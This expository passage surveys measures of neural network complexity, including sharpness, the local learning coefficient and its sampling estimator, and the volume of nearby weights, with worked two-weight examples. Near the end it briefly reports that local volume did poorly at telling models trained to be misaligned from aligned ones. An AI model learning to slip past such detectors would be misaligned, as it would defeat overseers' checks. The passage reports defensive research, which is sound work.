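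The rule is less exact outside full-batch gradient descent. Standard momentum, which carries a fraction β of each step into the next, changes the limit to (2 + 2β)/η. With cross-entropy loss, the −log p used for classification, the sharpness usually drops at the end of training because the predictions become very confident. When each step uses a small batch of examples, the sharpness doesn't settle at a fixed value, though larger steps and smaller batches keep it lower. The initial increase is also weaker in wide networks, in shallow networks and on easy tasks. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that sharpness is related to performance on new data.

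A similar dependence appears in language models, which use small batches and more elaborate optimizers. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a transformer with 160 million weights on up to 100 billion tokens, holding the step size constant and then shrinking it to zero from several points in training. The largest eigenvalue and the trace jumped whenever the step size shrank. All of the leading eigenvalues rose during the decay, whereas only the largest had risen during the constant phase, and only at first. Runs with larger peak step sizes ended with lower sharpness.

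All of this is compatible with equating sharpness with description length. The loss also falls as the step size shrinks, so the network may be acquiring finer detail that takes more bits to specify. In the same experiments, the error from rounding the weights to four bits rose along with the curvature, as Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's argument predicts. A run that stops before the step size has decayed will tend to look flat, but the measurements cannot show whether this is because the network has learned less or because large steps kept it away from sharp regions. Comparing checkpoints at the same step size, the same batch size and a similar loss removes part of this ambiguity, but it also rules out most comparisons between an underfit network and the finished one.

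## The learning coefficient and why its definition needs a minimum

The learning coefficient avoids two problems with curvature measures. Those measures can give different values to different weights that compute the same function, and they miss directions in which the loss rises more slowly than a parabola. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with redundant weights. Watanabe's original coefficient describes all of a model's best weights together. Lau and colleagues introduced the local version, which describes a single minimum of the loss and can therefore differ between two trained networks.

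### How fast the volume of good weights shrinks

Let w* be a local minimum, and let V(ε) again be the volume of the nearby weights whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than the tolerance ε. A description length calculated from V(ε) depends on ε, so the learning coefficient instead measures how fast V(ε) shrinks as ε goes to zero.

In a regular model the loss near a minimum is a parabola in every direction. If the curvature in one direction is h, the excess loss stays below ε up to a distance of √(2ε/h). Each of the d directions therefore contributes a factor of √ε:

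V(ε) ≈ c·ε^(d/2).

The curvatures affect only the constant c. Watanabe proved that singular models follow a similar law with a different exponent:

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. In a regular model, λ is half the parameter count and m is 1. A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so more weights do nearly as well as w*. When m is 1, halving an already small tolerance adds λ bits to the description length.

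Lau and colleagues compare two losses that each have two weights. For w₁² + w₂², the weights within tolerance form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1, half the number of weights. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes, which leaves far more room. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the condition w₁²w₂⁴ < ε means that |w₁| is less than √ε/w₂², and integrating over w₂ gives

V(ε) = 8·ε^(1/4) − 4·ε^(1/2).

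The first term dominates as ε shrinks, so λ = 1/4. At a tolerance of 0.0001, the disc covers less than 0.01% of the square, while the region for w₁²w₂⁴ covers 19%.

In the two-weight model y = a·b·x plus noise, the excess loss ½(ab − 0.5)² is below ε when ab is within √(2ε) of 0.5. The weights that meet this condition form a band along the curve of solutions, with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. A regular model with two weights would have λ = 1. The result also depends on the true slope. If it were 0 instead of 0.5, the excess loss would be ½(ab)² and the solutions would be the two axes. At the origin, where the axes cross, λ would still be 1/2, but m would be 2 because the crossing adds volume.

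The definition requires w* to be a local minimum, but it does not require any weights to match the truth exactly. If the truth is 0.5·x + 0.3·x², the loss still exceeds its minimum by ½(ab − 0.5)², and λ is still 1/2.

To calculate λ exactly, mathematicians look for coordinates in which the excess loss is a product of powers, then read λ from the exponents. A theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that such coordinates exist, but finding them is hard. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) lists the few model families for which λ is known, including deep linear networks, and proves upper bounds on λ for networks with one hidden layer.

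These bounds can be far below half the parameter count. For example, suppose a network has one input, one output and 100 hidden units that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, and the true output is pure noise around zero. The network has 200 weights, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 100. As Kurumadani describes it, the bound comes from adding up the orders of the nonzero derivatives of tanh at zero (1, 3, 5 and so on) until the total reaches the number of weights between the input and the hidden layer, which is 100 here. The first ten odd numbers add up to 100, so λ is at most half of ten, or 5. With a single input, the bound agrees with the known exact values.

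### The log n term and a code that achieves it

Watanabe's main reason for using λ is that it appears in the Bayesian free energy, which measures how well a whole region of weights explains the data. For a neighbourhood B of w* and a prior density φ,

Fₙ = −log ∫_B exp(−n·Lₙ(w))·φ(w) dw.

Weights whose excess loss is below about 1/n contribute nearly as much as w* itself, and weights with a much larger excess contribute almost nothing. The integral is therefore roughly exp(−n·Lₙ(w*)) times V(1/n), and V(1/n) shrinks like n^−λ. Taking the logarithm gives

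Fₙ ≈ n·Lₙ(w*) + λ·log n.

An older approximation replaces λ with d/2 and adds half the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant. At the fitted network (0.707, 0.707), one eigenvalue of the Hessian is zero, so the determinant is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity.

The formula describes a trade-off between fit and complexity. Suppose one minimum has a loss 0.01 nats lower than another's but a learning coefficient 20 higher. The simpler minimum has the lower free energy until 0.01·n exceeds 20·log n, which happens at about 20,000 examples. After that, Bayesian learning favors the more complex one. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ also influences which solutions ordinary training finds, but note that the proofs cover only Bayesian learning.

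Urdshals and colleagues derive the same term from description length. They measure a two-part code by its redundancy, the number of extra nats it uses compared with a code built from the true distribution. The sender and receiver agree on a finite grid of distributions, such that every distribution the model can produce has a KL divergence of at most ε to some grid point. A grid point's codeword has length

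log( Vol(W) / V(ε) ),

where Vol(W) is the volume of the whole weight space and V(ε) is the volume of the weights whose distributions lie within ε of that point. A distribution that many weight settings can produce therefore gets a short codeword.

A coarse grid saves on the codeword but costs up to about n·ε nats on the data. A very fine grid specifies the distribution more precisely than n examples can justify. The best choice is to make ε proportional to 1/n, which gives a redundancy of

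Rₙ = λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n + a bounded term.

The theorem assumes that the true distribution is realizable, the examples are independent, and no outcome has a probability too close to zero. For text, Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full context window as one independent example.

This result assumes the sender transmits the grid point closest to the best fit. If the sender transmitted the underfit network (0.2, 0.2) instead, each example would take an extra 0.106 nats to encode. For a thousand examples that is 106 nats, compared with about 3.5 nats for λ·log n. The extra length from the poor fit grows in proportion to n, so the learning coefficient soon has little effect on the total.

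The learning coefficient also avoids Dinh and colleagues' objection about rescaled weights. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates multiplies volumes near w* by a factor between two positive constants, which changes c but not λ. In the network with one hidden ReLU unit, the solutions (0.707, 0.707) and (70.7, 0.00707) therefore have the same learning coefficient.

Lau and colleagues stress that the invariance holds only in the limit, because the volume at any fixed tolerance changes. The invariance also doesn't extend to different architectures. They agree, in reply to a criticism by Joar Skalse, that λ measures how complex a function is for one particular model to implement.

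### Away from a minimum the exponent is zero

Suppose now that the gradient g at some weights w₀ is not zero. For a small step u,

L(w₀ + u) − L(w₀) ≈ g·u.

When the gradient at w₀ is nonzero, the loss is lower than at w₀ in about half of any small ball around w₀. All of those weights satisfy L(w) − L(w₀) < ε for every positive ε, so V(ε) levels off at about half the volume of the ball as ε goes to zero. A constant volume corresponds to ε⁰, so the exponent is zero. If we accepted this exponent as a learning coefficient, every network with a nonzero gradient would count as maximally simple, whatever it had learned.

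A saddle has the same problem even though its gradient is zero. The origin of the two-weight model is a saddle, and nearby points have lower loss wherever a and b have the same sign, which is half of the plane.

Requiring the loss to stay within ε of its current value, above or below, does not solve the problem. In a small enough ball around w₀, the weights that qualify form a thin slab around a surface of constant loss. The slab's thickness is proportional to ε, so its volume is too, and the exponent is 1 for every network with a nonzero gradient at w₀, whatever its architecture.

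The free energy formula also fails, because the lowest loss in the neighbourhood dominates the integral. In a ball of radius 0.1 around (0.2, 0.2), the lowest loss is about 0.015 nats below the loss at the centre. If we subtract n·Lₙ(w₀) from the free energy and divide by log n, as we would to find λ at a minimum, the leading term is −0.015·n/log n, which is about −16 for 10,000 examples and about −1,070 for a million.

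### What the standard estimate returns

Nobody can calculate V(ε) directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ by sampling weights. Let K(w) be the excess loss over the minimum, and consider the integral of exp(−nβ·K(w)) for some positive number β. By the volume law, the integral shrinks like (nβ)^−λ. The derivative of its negative logarithm with respect to nβ is the average of K under the corresponding distribution, so this average must be about λ/(nβ). Multiplying by nβ recovers λ. Their estimator therefore has the form

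λ̂ = nβ·( E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w₀) ),

where the average is over weights drawn with a density proportional to

exp( −nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w₀‖² ).

The inverse temperature β controls how strongly the loss affects the samples, and the value recommended in Watanabe's theory is β = 1/log n. The number γ is the strength of a pull towards w₀ that keeps the samples nearby. To draw the samples, the experimenters start at w₀ and repeatedly take a small gradient step on a batch of examples, adding the pull and Gaussian noise each time.

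The estimator gives a number at any weights, including those of an underfit network. A quadratic approximation to the loss shows what that number means. The calculation is not in any of the papers cited here, but it needs only standard formulas for Gaussian averages. Along an eigenvector of the Hessian with curvature hᵢ and slope gᵢ, the sampling distribution is Gaussian, with

variance = 1/(nβ·hᵢ + γ) and mean = −nβ·gᵢ/(nβ·hᵢ + γ),

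as long as nβ·hᵢ + γ is positive. Averaging gᵢu + ½hᵢu² over this distribution, summing over the directions and writing α = γ/(nβ) gives

λ̂ ≈ ½·Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + α) − nβ·Σ gᵢ²·(hᵢ/2 + α)/(hᵢ + α)².

Every slope is zero at a minimum, so the estimate there is half the effective dimension of the previous section, with α = γ/(nβ). Anywhere else, the gradient lowers the estimate. Urdshals and colleagues use nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for language models, which makes α equal to 10. With these settings, the formula gives the following values for the two-weight model.

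| Network | From curvature | From the gradient | Estimate | True λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underfit (0.2, 0.2) | 0.002 | −0.054 | −0.05 | not defined |
| Fitted (0.707, 0.707) | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.5 |

The estimate for the fitted network is eleven times too small, even though the network is at a minimum. With α = 10, a direction needs a curvature of 10 to count as half constrained, but the largest curvature here is 1. Weakening the pull to γ = 1 and increasing nβ to 100 reduces α to 0.01 and raises the estimate to 0.495.

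The same change makes the estimate worse for the underfit network. Once α falls below 0.38, the pull is too weak to hold the samples against the downward curvature, and they move to the curve of solutions. With γ = 1, β = 1/log n and n = 10,000 examples, the samples settle where the loss is about 0.106 nats lower, and the estimate is about −114.

Lau and colleagues warn that estimates can be negative when the weights are not near a local minimum. Smaller steps, shorter runs or a stronger pull can prevent this by keeping the samples close to the starting weights. They also warn that samples kept this close may explore too little, and that a strong pull can outweigh the effect of the loss. They recommend setting γ, the strength of the pull, between 1 and 10, far below 300.

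A positive estimate doesn't prove that the network is at a minimum. When the curvatures are small compared with α, the gradient lowers the estimate by about (nβ)²·‖g‖²/γ, which is 3·‖g‖² with nβ = 30 and γ = 300. A gradient of length 1 would then lower an estimate of several hundred by only 3, which an experimenter would probably not notice.

### Two ways to supply a minimum

Researchers regularly get stable, positive estimates of the learning coefficient for language models that are unlikely to be at a minimum of their loss. In *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, Chen and Murfet (2025) propose that these estimates describe a coarser learning problem, and that the weights may be at a minimum for that problem. They arrange the probabilities of the next tokens, given the preceding ones, in a matrix and split it into patterns of decreasing strength, which they call modes. For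 example, one mode in a large collection of text predicts a closing bracket after certain pairs of tokens. Removing the weak modes leaves a coarser distribution that keeps the main patterns.

Their theorem gives a condition under which an estimate can't be used to tell the coarse distribution from the true one. If replacing one with the other barely changes the loss or its gradient at any weights the sampling reaches, then, with enough data, the two estimates are close with high probability. To prove this, they run the sampling for both distributions with identical noise and show that the two paths stay close.

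The proof requires every curvature of the loss to be below γ/(nβ), so that the pull towards w₀ brings the paths together faster than the curvature can drive them apart. For a *Pythia* model with 6.9 billion weights, Chen and Murfet used nβ = 10 and γ = 300, so the limit is 30. They found no published estimates of the Hessian's eigenvalues for large transformers, and the estimate they cite for a small trained image classifier is 150. Since γ/(nβ) is also the α in the quadratic formula, the theorem applies only where each direction counts as less than half constrained, which means the pull influences the samples more than the loss does.

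The theorem does not show that trained weights are a minimum of the coarser loss. Chen and Murfet consider this more plausible than the weights being a minimum of the full loss, but they don't prove it. It can hold for a deep linear network that has fully learned the strongest pattern and not begun to learn the next. The two-weight network at (0.2, 0.2) is a counterexample because it is partway through learning its only pattern. Its slope is 0.04, but the coarser loss has its minimum at a slope of 0.5 if the pattern is kept and at 0 if it is removed.

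Even where this repair works, the resulting λ describes the coarser problem, and the temperature affects how coarse that problem is. Raising the inverse temperature β makes the estimate sensitive to weaker patterns. Two underfit networks measured with the same settings could therefore be at minima of different problems.

We can instead replace the loss with the divergence from the network's own outputs:

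K₀(w) = E[ KL( p(y | x, w₀) ‖ p(y | x, w) ) ].

K₀ is zero at w₀ and never negative, so w₀ is a minimum of K₀ no matter where training stopped. Urdshals and colleagues state the volume law for every non-negative analytic function, including K₀ for networks with smooth activation functions. They don't apply the law to a network's own outputs, but it implies that λ is well defined in that case.

In the two-weight model, K₀(w) = ½(ab − a₀b₀)², where a₀ and b₀ are the network's current weights. The weights within tolerance form a band around the curve on which ab equals the current slope. Near the network itself, the width of the band is

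2·√(2ε) / √(a₀² + b₀²).

This width is 10·√ε for the underfit network and 2.8·√ε for the fitted one. Both widths shrink in proportion to √ε, so λ = 1/2 for both networks, and the exponent alone doesn't distinguish them. The widths differ in the constant c, which affects the volume at a fixed tolerance but not the learning coefficient.

The same should happen in much larger networks. If the rank r of the Fisher matrix is the same at all weights near w₀, the outputs there depend on only r combinations of the weights, and λ = r/2. In a network with smooth activation functions, the rank is at its maximum everywhere except on a set of weights with zero volume. A random initialization almost certainly lies outside that set, and ordinary training steps are unlikely to land in it. The exponent would therefore usually be the same at every checkpoint, including the untrained one.

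An estimate at finite settings can still differ between checkpoints. If we use K₀ in place of the loss, the gradient at w₀ is zero and the Hessian is the Fisher matrix, so the quadratic formula gives half the Fisher version of effective dimension. With α = 10, the estimate is 0.004 for the underfit network and 0.045 for the fitted one. But it has the same drawbacks as the Fisher version of effective dimension.

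### Tests on networks with known and unknown values

Deep linear networks multiply their input by a series of weight matrices and have no nonlinear units. Miki Aoyagi derived an exact formula for their learning coefficients, so Lau and colleagues could use them to test the estimator. For the smallest example, the two-weight model, the formula gives λ = 1/2. For larger networks, λ tends to fall as layers are added, even though the number of weights rises.

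The researchers generated several hundred random networks with between about a thousand and 100 million weights. The largest had up to 40 hidden layers and up to 3,000 units per layer. To make the solutions more degenerate, they reduced the rank of half the weight matrices, on average, at random. For each network, they generated between 100,000 and a million training examples and sampled weights for 10,000 to 50,000 steps with γ = 1. They discarded the first 90% of each run.

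The estimates closely followed the theoretical values across all sizes. They remained accurate when the researchers started from weights found by 50,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent instead of from the exact solution. This suggests that the estimator tolerates the small errors of a nearly finished run, but the experiment didn't test networks whose training stopped early. The comparison is also slightly mismatched, because Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest learning coefficient among all the best solutions, while the estimates describe one solution chosen at random. Lau's team expected little difference between the two but could not rule out a larger one.

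Nobody knows the true learning coefficient λ for ResNet18, so the absolute values of its estimates can't be checked. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend comparing estimates only between networks that differ in one factor. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they estimated λ at regular intervals throughout each run and repeated every setting with five random seeds. A stronger explicit penalty on large weights lowered the estimate.

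Many of these checkpoints came from early in training, when the network was clearly underfit. The researchers chose the sampling settings once for each set of experiments and removed negative or divergent estimates by hand. They report that these were too rare to change the curves. But being far from a minimum is one cause of negative estimates, so removing them may have discarded some evidence that the method was failing at early checkpoints.

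The settings also suggest that the length of the sampling run affected the results. In the experiments that varied the training step size, the sampling noise had a variance of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step and each run lasted 3,000 steps. In a flat direction, the noise would move a weight by about 0.02 over the run, while the pull toward the checkpoint with γ = 1 would need around 10 million steps to have its full effect. The samples therefore stayed close to the checkpoint mainly because the runs were short. A rough calculation for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images suggests the sampling had time to settle only in directions with a curvature of about 1 or more.

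### The limits that its developers state

Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge problems with current estimates for large networks. The theory of the sampling method assumes long runs and step sizes that shrink over time, and some of its technical conditions don't hold for all neural networks. Their runs on *Pythia* lasted 100 or 200 steps, and a single estimate for the model with 6.9 billion weights took about 3.5 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

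Multiplying by nβ should in theory cancel the effect of temperature, but in practice changing the temperature changes the estimate. Watanabe's recommended value was too small for stable estimation in their experiments, so they set nβ to 30. They therefore compare checkpoints of one model at fixed settings, hypothesizing that the effect of temperature does not distort the comparison. As their main independent check, they compare the estimates with how well the same checkpoints tolerate rounding.

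The estimates are also implausibly low. They are in the hundreds for *Pythia* models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, which Urdshals and colleagues list among the method's serious problems. One reason may be that, under the quadratic formula with α = 10, a direction with a curvature of 0.01 adds only 0.0005 to the estimate, although at a regular minimum it would add 0.5 to λ itself. At these settings, the estimate could therefore miss almost all of the contribution from millions of weakly constrained directions.

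## The volume of weights that behave like the network

The learning coefficient ignores the constant in the volume law, but in the two-weight model only that constant distinguished the underfit network from the fitted one. An alternative is to fix the tolerance and report the volume itself. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) measures a network's complexity as the negative logarithm of the probability that a randomly initialized network behaves almost like it.

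### A neighbourhood centred on the checkpoint

Let w₀ be the checkpoint and P the distribution from which its initial weights were drawn. For any weights w, let K₀(w) be the KL divergence from the checkpoint's outputs, which replaced the loss in the previous section and is averaged here over a chosen set of inputs. K₀ is zero at w₀, so the checkpoint need not be at a minimum of the loss. The neighbourhood A contains every w for which K₀ stays below a cutoff ε along the whole straight line from w₀ to w, which makes A a star domain. The local volume is P(A), and the complexity is −log P(A).

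Scherlis and Belrose also define a version that uses the loss in place of K₀. A network whose loss is above the cutoff has no neighbourhood under this version, so it can't be used for many underfit networks. The K₀ version needs inputs but no labels.

Volume is measured with the initialization distribution because ordinary volume is often infinite. In a set of handwritten digits, for example, some pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing an output. If the initialization distribution is Gaussian, each of these weights contributes a factor of 1 to the volume.

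### The two-weight model over the whole square

Suppose the prior is uniform over the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, and a network counts as equivalent if its slope is within 0.01 of the original. This tolerance corresponds to a cutoff of 0.00005 nats. Under this prior, the slope s = ab has density −½·ln|s|, so slopes near zero are the most common. Integrating the density over an interval of slopes gives the interval's probability, and the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability is the number of bits.

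| Weights | Slope | Share of the square | Bits, whole square | Bits, straight lines only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 5.6% | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Underfit (0.2, 0.2) | 0.04 | 3.2% | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| (0.04, 1) | 0.04 | 3.2% | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Fitted (0.707, 0.707) | 0.5 | 0.69% | 7.2 | 8.5 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | 0.0025% | 15.3 | 15.3 |

The underfit network is simpler than the fitted one by about 2.2 bits, even though the exponent λ is 1/2 for both. This gap hardly changes if we shrink the tolerance further. The volume over the whole square depends only on the function, so (0.2, 0.2) and (0.04, 1) get the same value. The volume in the last column also depends on the starting point, because it includes only weights that a straight line from that point can reach without leaving the neighbourhood. The curve of equivalent weights bends, so how much of it a straight line can reach varies with the starting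 point.

This measure of complexity, like the Fisher version of effective dimension, does not depend on what the correct answer is. The slope of −1 is badly wrong and has the highest complexity in the table.

*You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* argues for measuring the exponent that describes how the volume scales with the tolerance, rather than the volume itself. With enough data, a difference in exponent outweighs any constant, but only slowly, because the exponent multiplies log n, which is only about 14 for a million examples. When two networks have the same exponent, as here, they can be compared only by the constant.

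### A description length that is also a PAC-Bayes penalty

Let Q be the prior restricted to A, so that it has density p(w)/P(A) inside A and zero outside. Then

KL(Q ‖ P) = E_Q[ log( q(w)/p(w) ) ] = log( 1/P(A) ) = −log P(A).

The complexity, −ln P(A), is therefore exactly the KL term of a PAC-Bayes bound. No distribution confined to A has a smaller KL divergence from P. Using this value in the bound limits the average error of the networks in A. The Gaussian posteriors in the PAC-Bayes section needed a noise width for every weight, but here a single cutoff determines Q.

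The same number is also a description length, because a sender needs about −log₂ P(A) bits to transmit a member of A if any member will do. This message corresponds to the model's codeword in the two-part code that Urdshals and colleagues analyse, except that it encodes weights that match the checkpoint's behaviour instead of weights that best fit the data.

The guarantee covers the average network in A, not the checkpoint, but we can bound the difference between their errors. By Pinsker's inequality, if the average KL divergence between two networks is below ε, their output probabilities differ by at most √(ε/2) on average, which is 0.07 for ε = 0.01. If a classifier samples its answer from its output distribution, the checkpoint's error is therefore within 0.07 of the error of every network in A. This bound holds only on the inputs used to define A, so extending it to new data requires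 defining A over the whole input distribution.

We also need to know P(A), or at least a lower bound on it, because an overestimate can make the guarantee false, while an underestimate only makes it weaker than necessary.

### Estimating the volume from random directions

Scherlis and Belrose build on a method from W. Ronny Huang and colleagues. They pick a random direction u, then use a binary search to find the distance r(u) at which K₀ reaches the cutoff. In N dimensions, the ordinary volume of a star domain is

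volume = (S/N) · E[ r(u)^N ],

where S is the surface area of the unit sphere and the average is over all directions. For a Gaussian prior, they integrate the prior's density along each ray instead. Each ray needs only a few evaluations of the network, and no gradients.

The estimate would be exact if it were averaged over infinitely many rays. Scherlis and Belrose report that with a realistic number of rays, it is usually millions of orders of magnitude too small. This happens because a few very long rays account for most of the volume, and random sampling almost never finds them.

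For example, suppose that the neighbourhood is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 in half of its directions and 100 in the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball of radius 10, the geometric mean of these radii. But a random ray has components in all directions, and the short ones limit it to a distance of about 1.4 before it leaves the ellipsoid. The estimate is therefore too small by a factor of about 7 per dimension, or about 850,000 orders of magnitude for a network with a million weights.

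Importance sampling reduces the error by stretching the random directions towards those in which the network is less sensitive, then dividing by a correction factor so that the average stays exact. The stretching can use the Hessian or, for large networks, the running average of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps. On a small digit classifier with 4,810 weights, Adam's running average worked much better than the full Hessian, which surprised the experimenters. Stretching by the Fisher matrix gave almost the same result as not stretching.

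Large overestimates are unlikely. The estimate is never negative and its average equals the true volume, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it exceeds the true volume by a factor of k is at most 1/k. Scherlis and Belrose treat the estimate as a high-confidence lower bound on volume, which gives the upper bound on complexity that a PAC-Bayes guarantee requires.

The binary search assumes that K₀ crosses the cutoff only once along each ray. If a ray leaves the neighbourhood and re-enters it, the search may return the later crossing, and then the guarantee from Markov's inequality no longer holds. Comparing networks is also harder than bounding the volume for one, because the estimate may be further below the true volume for one network than for another. Compressed file sizes have the same problem. Scherlis and Belrose suggest checking the estimates with the sampler used for learning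 coefficients. Running it at a series of temperatures would give a volume, though much more slowly.

### Thirty-nine bits per weight

Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a random initialization of Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, has a one in 10 to the power 3.6 × 10⁸ chance of landing within 0.01 nats of the trained model. They measured this divergence on 20 held-out text sequences, or 10,926 tokens. Multiplying the exponent by log₂ 10 gives a complexity of about 1.2 billion bits, or nearly 39 bits per weight.

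That is far too many bits for a shortest description. Storing each weight in half precision takes only 16 bits, and the stored model would almost certainly behave like the original. The figure is also large as a PAC-Bayes penalty. It equals about 830 million nats, so bringing the penalty down to 0.5 would take 1.7 billion independent examples. The choice of cutoff can't explain the excess, because a cutoff ten times looser saves only about 1.7 bits per weight in these experiments.

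One explanation is that the estimate falls short of the true volume, for the reasons above. The other is that the initialization distribution is a poor code for trained weights. Under a Gaussian prior, a weight t standard deviations from the centre takes about 0.72·t² more bits to encode than one at the centre, no matter how much noise it tolerates. That is 18 extra bits at five standard deviations and 26 at six. Half precision uses 16 bits for every weight, regardless of its distance from the centre.

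A rough calculation suggests that the prior accounts for much of the excess. A typical random ray behaves like Gaussian noise of equal width on every weight, so the estimate without importance sampling is close to the Gaussian KL formula from the PAC-Bayes section. If the weights had stayed near the prior's centre, 39 bits per weight would mean noise about two trillionths (2⁻³⁹) as wide as the prior. Single-precision arithmetic has 24 significant bits, so it would round away changes that small in most weights, and the binary search could not have measured them.

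If the prior is responsible, the number may be correct but measure something unhelpful. *Does Compression Imply Generalization* (2026) uses a different reference, the distribution over trained weights that the training algorithm itself produces on the given inputs. Weights that the algorithm often reaches would then take few bits to describe, however far they had moved from initialization. The paper proves that the extra bits a loss-curve code uses while the network is learning give an upper limit on this description length.

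### The slope against the cutoff

Scherlis and Belrose also varied the cutoff. For Pythia 31M, the slope of log volume against log cutoff was consistent with half the number of weights. ConvNeXt Atto, an image classifier with 3.4 million weights, gave a similar result for cutoffs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats. A regular model would give the same slope, but researchers who estimate learning coefficients find far smaller values.

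Scherlis and Belrose offer two possible reasons for the difference. Their cost function is K₀, which may be less degenerate than the training loss, and their Gaussian prior limits how much the flat directions contribute. The second reason is puzzling because a direction that the prior cuts off at a fixed width adds nothing to the slope, so the cutoff should lower the slope.

The first reason is also hard to accept for ConvNeXt. Its volume was measured on 1,024 images with ten classes, which leaves nine free probabilities per image. The Fisher matrix on those images therefore has rank at most 9,216. By the rank argument in the previous section, the exponent for the full volume should be at most 4,608, not 1.7 million.

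The estimator itself can produce the larger slope. Along a ray, K₀ is roughly ½·r²·uᵀFu, where F is the Fisher matrix, so the ray reaches the cutoff at

r = √( 2ε / uᵀFu ).

A random direction is almost never exactly flat, so the length r of every sampled ray grows as √ε, and its contribution r^N grows as ε^(N/2), whatever the rank of F. Flat directions could change this exponent only through rays too rare to appear in the sample. In the two-weight model, the true exponent is 1/2 over the whole square and 3/4 for the underfit network's star domain, but a small sample of random rays would give 1. The measured slope is therefore only weak evidence that networks are close to regular.

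### Networks trained to overfit

The strongest support for local volume as a measure of complexity comes from networks that Scherlis and Belrose trained to generalize badly. Following Huang and colleagues, they trained ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that rewarded poor performance on a separate "poison" set. The network still had a low training loss but did worse on new images.

The poisoned network ended with the smaller local volume, with or without importance sampling, so it was the more complex of the two. The measurement used held-out images and excluded the poison set. The ranking was the same on the clean part of the training data, where the two networks behaved almost identically.

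Earlier in training, until about step 30,000, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the extra term was only hindering learning at this stage, and the network's loss was worse on all three sets of images. It had learned less, so it was simpler. Its complexity overtook the ordinary network's only later, when it began to overfit. If both runs had stopped early, someone who took low complexity as a sign of good generalization would have picked the network with the worse loss.

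A network with a small volume can still generalize well. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the volume of the region around a trained network in which the training loss stays below 0.1. Adding wrongly labelled examples to the training data again led to smaller volumes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and about 3% was enough to show a difference. But networks trained on more data, all correctly labelled, also had smaller volumes, even when Fan and colleagues measured every network on the same small data set, and these networks generalized much better. On the image tasks, volume fell as a power law in the amount of data over three orders of magnitude.

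Both findings make sense if volume measures how much information the weights contain, because wrong labels and additional correct examples each give a network more to fit. The volume can't distinguish between these two kinds of information.

### Does training favour large volumes?

Many researchers became interested in volume through the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalize well because good solutions take up more of weight space than bad ones. On this view, gradient descent finds a good solution for much the same reason that random guessing would. The PAC-Bayes identity holds even if the hypothesis is false, but explaining deep learning in terms of volume requires the hypothesis to be true.

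Volume can be interpreted as the probability p that a random initialization succeeds. Finding a solution by guessing takes about 1/p tries, so the search is like choosing from a list of 1/p networks. The union bound for a finite list then gives a penalty that depends on −log p. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) trace this argument to earlier work and test how well guessing would do in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*.

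Choosing weights at random would almost never produce a network that fits hundreds of images, so the researchers used the Wang-Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through weight space and is less likely to move to accuracy levels it has already visited often, which lets it estimate how common each level is. Their networks had between about 76,000 and 152,000 weights, each equal to +1 or −1. They found the most common test accuracy among networks with no training errors and compared it with that of networks trained by gradient descent.

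| MNIST training images | Typical random solution | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

These figures are for the smallest of the three architectures. The gap shrank in most of the other cases too, though for a deeper network on MNIST it rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points when the number of images increased from 300 to 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce and that volume matters more as data increase. All their networks fit the training data perfectly, so the experiment doesn't show whether training favours large volumes before it finishes.

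EleutherAI, the research group where Scherlis and Belrose developed the method, has since reported disappointing results with it. In one study, the group measured the local volume of untrained networks with different depths, activation functions and weight scales. Earlier work using other complexity measures had found that deeper networks and larger weights give more complex functions, but local volume did not show this pattern. Volume generally fell as networks trained on modular addition, but it did not predict which networks would learn to generalize. Networks with ReLU and GELU activations had similar volumes, but more of the GELU networks generalized.

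EleutherAI later tested local volume as a detector of unusual behaviour. It did poorly at separating language models that other researchers had trained to be aligned from those trained to be misaligned. It also scored 0.38 at flagging anomalous inputs, where chance is 0.5 and the best alternative scored 0.76. The group has no current plans to continue this research. These results count against local volume as a practical tool, but they don't affect its meaning as a description length.

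### From volume to program length

Some theorists hope to connect volume with algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves a bound for a Bayesian learner that starts from a uniform prior over the weights. Choose any reference weights w* and any tolerance ε. The learner's total expected prediction error over N examples, in bits, is at most

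C(w*, ε) + N·ε + (total expected error of the network at w*).

Here C(w*, ε) is the negative base-2 logarithm of the fraction of weight space where the network's log-probabilities are within ε of those at w* on every possible input. This region doesn't have to be a star domain, and w* doesn't have to be a minimum. The bound also holds when the input distribution changes, which the usual theorems of singular learning theory do not allow. This generality requires the outputs to match on every input instead of on average.

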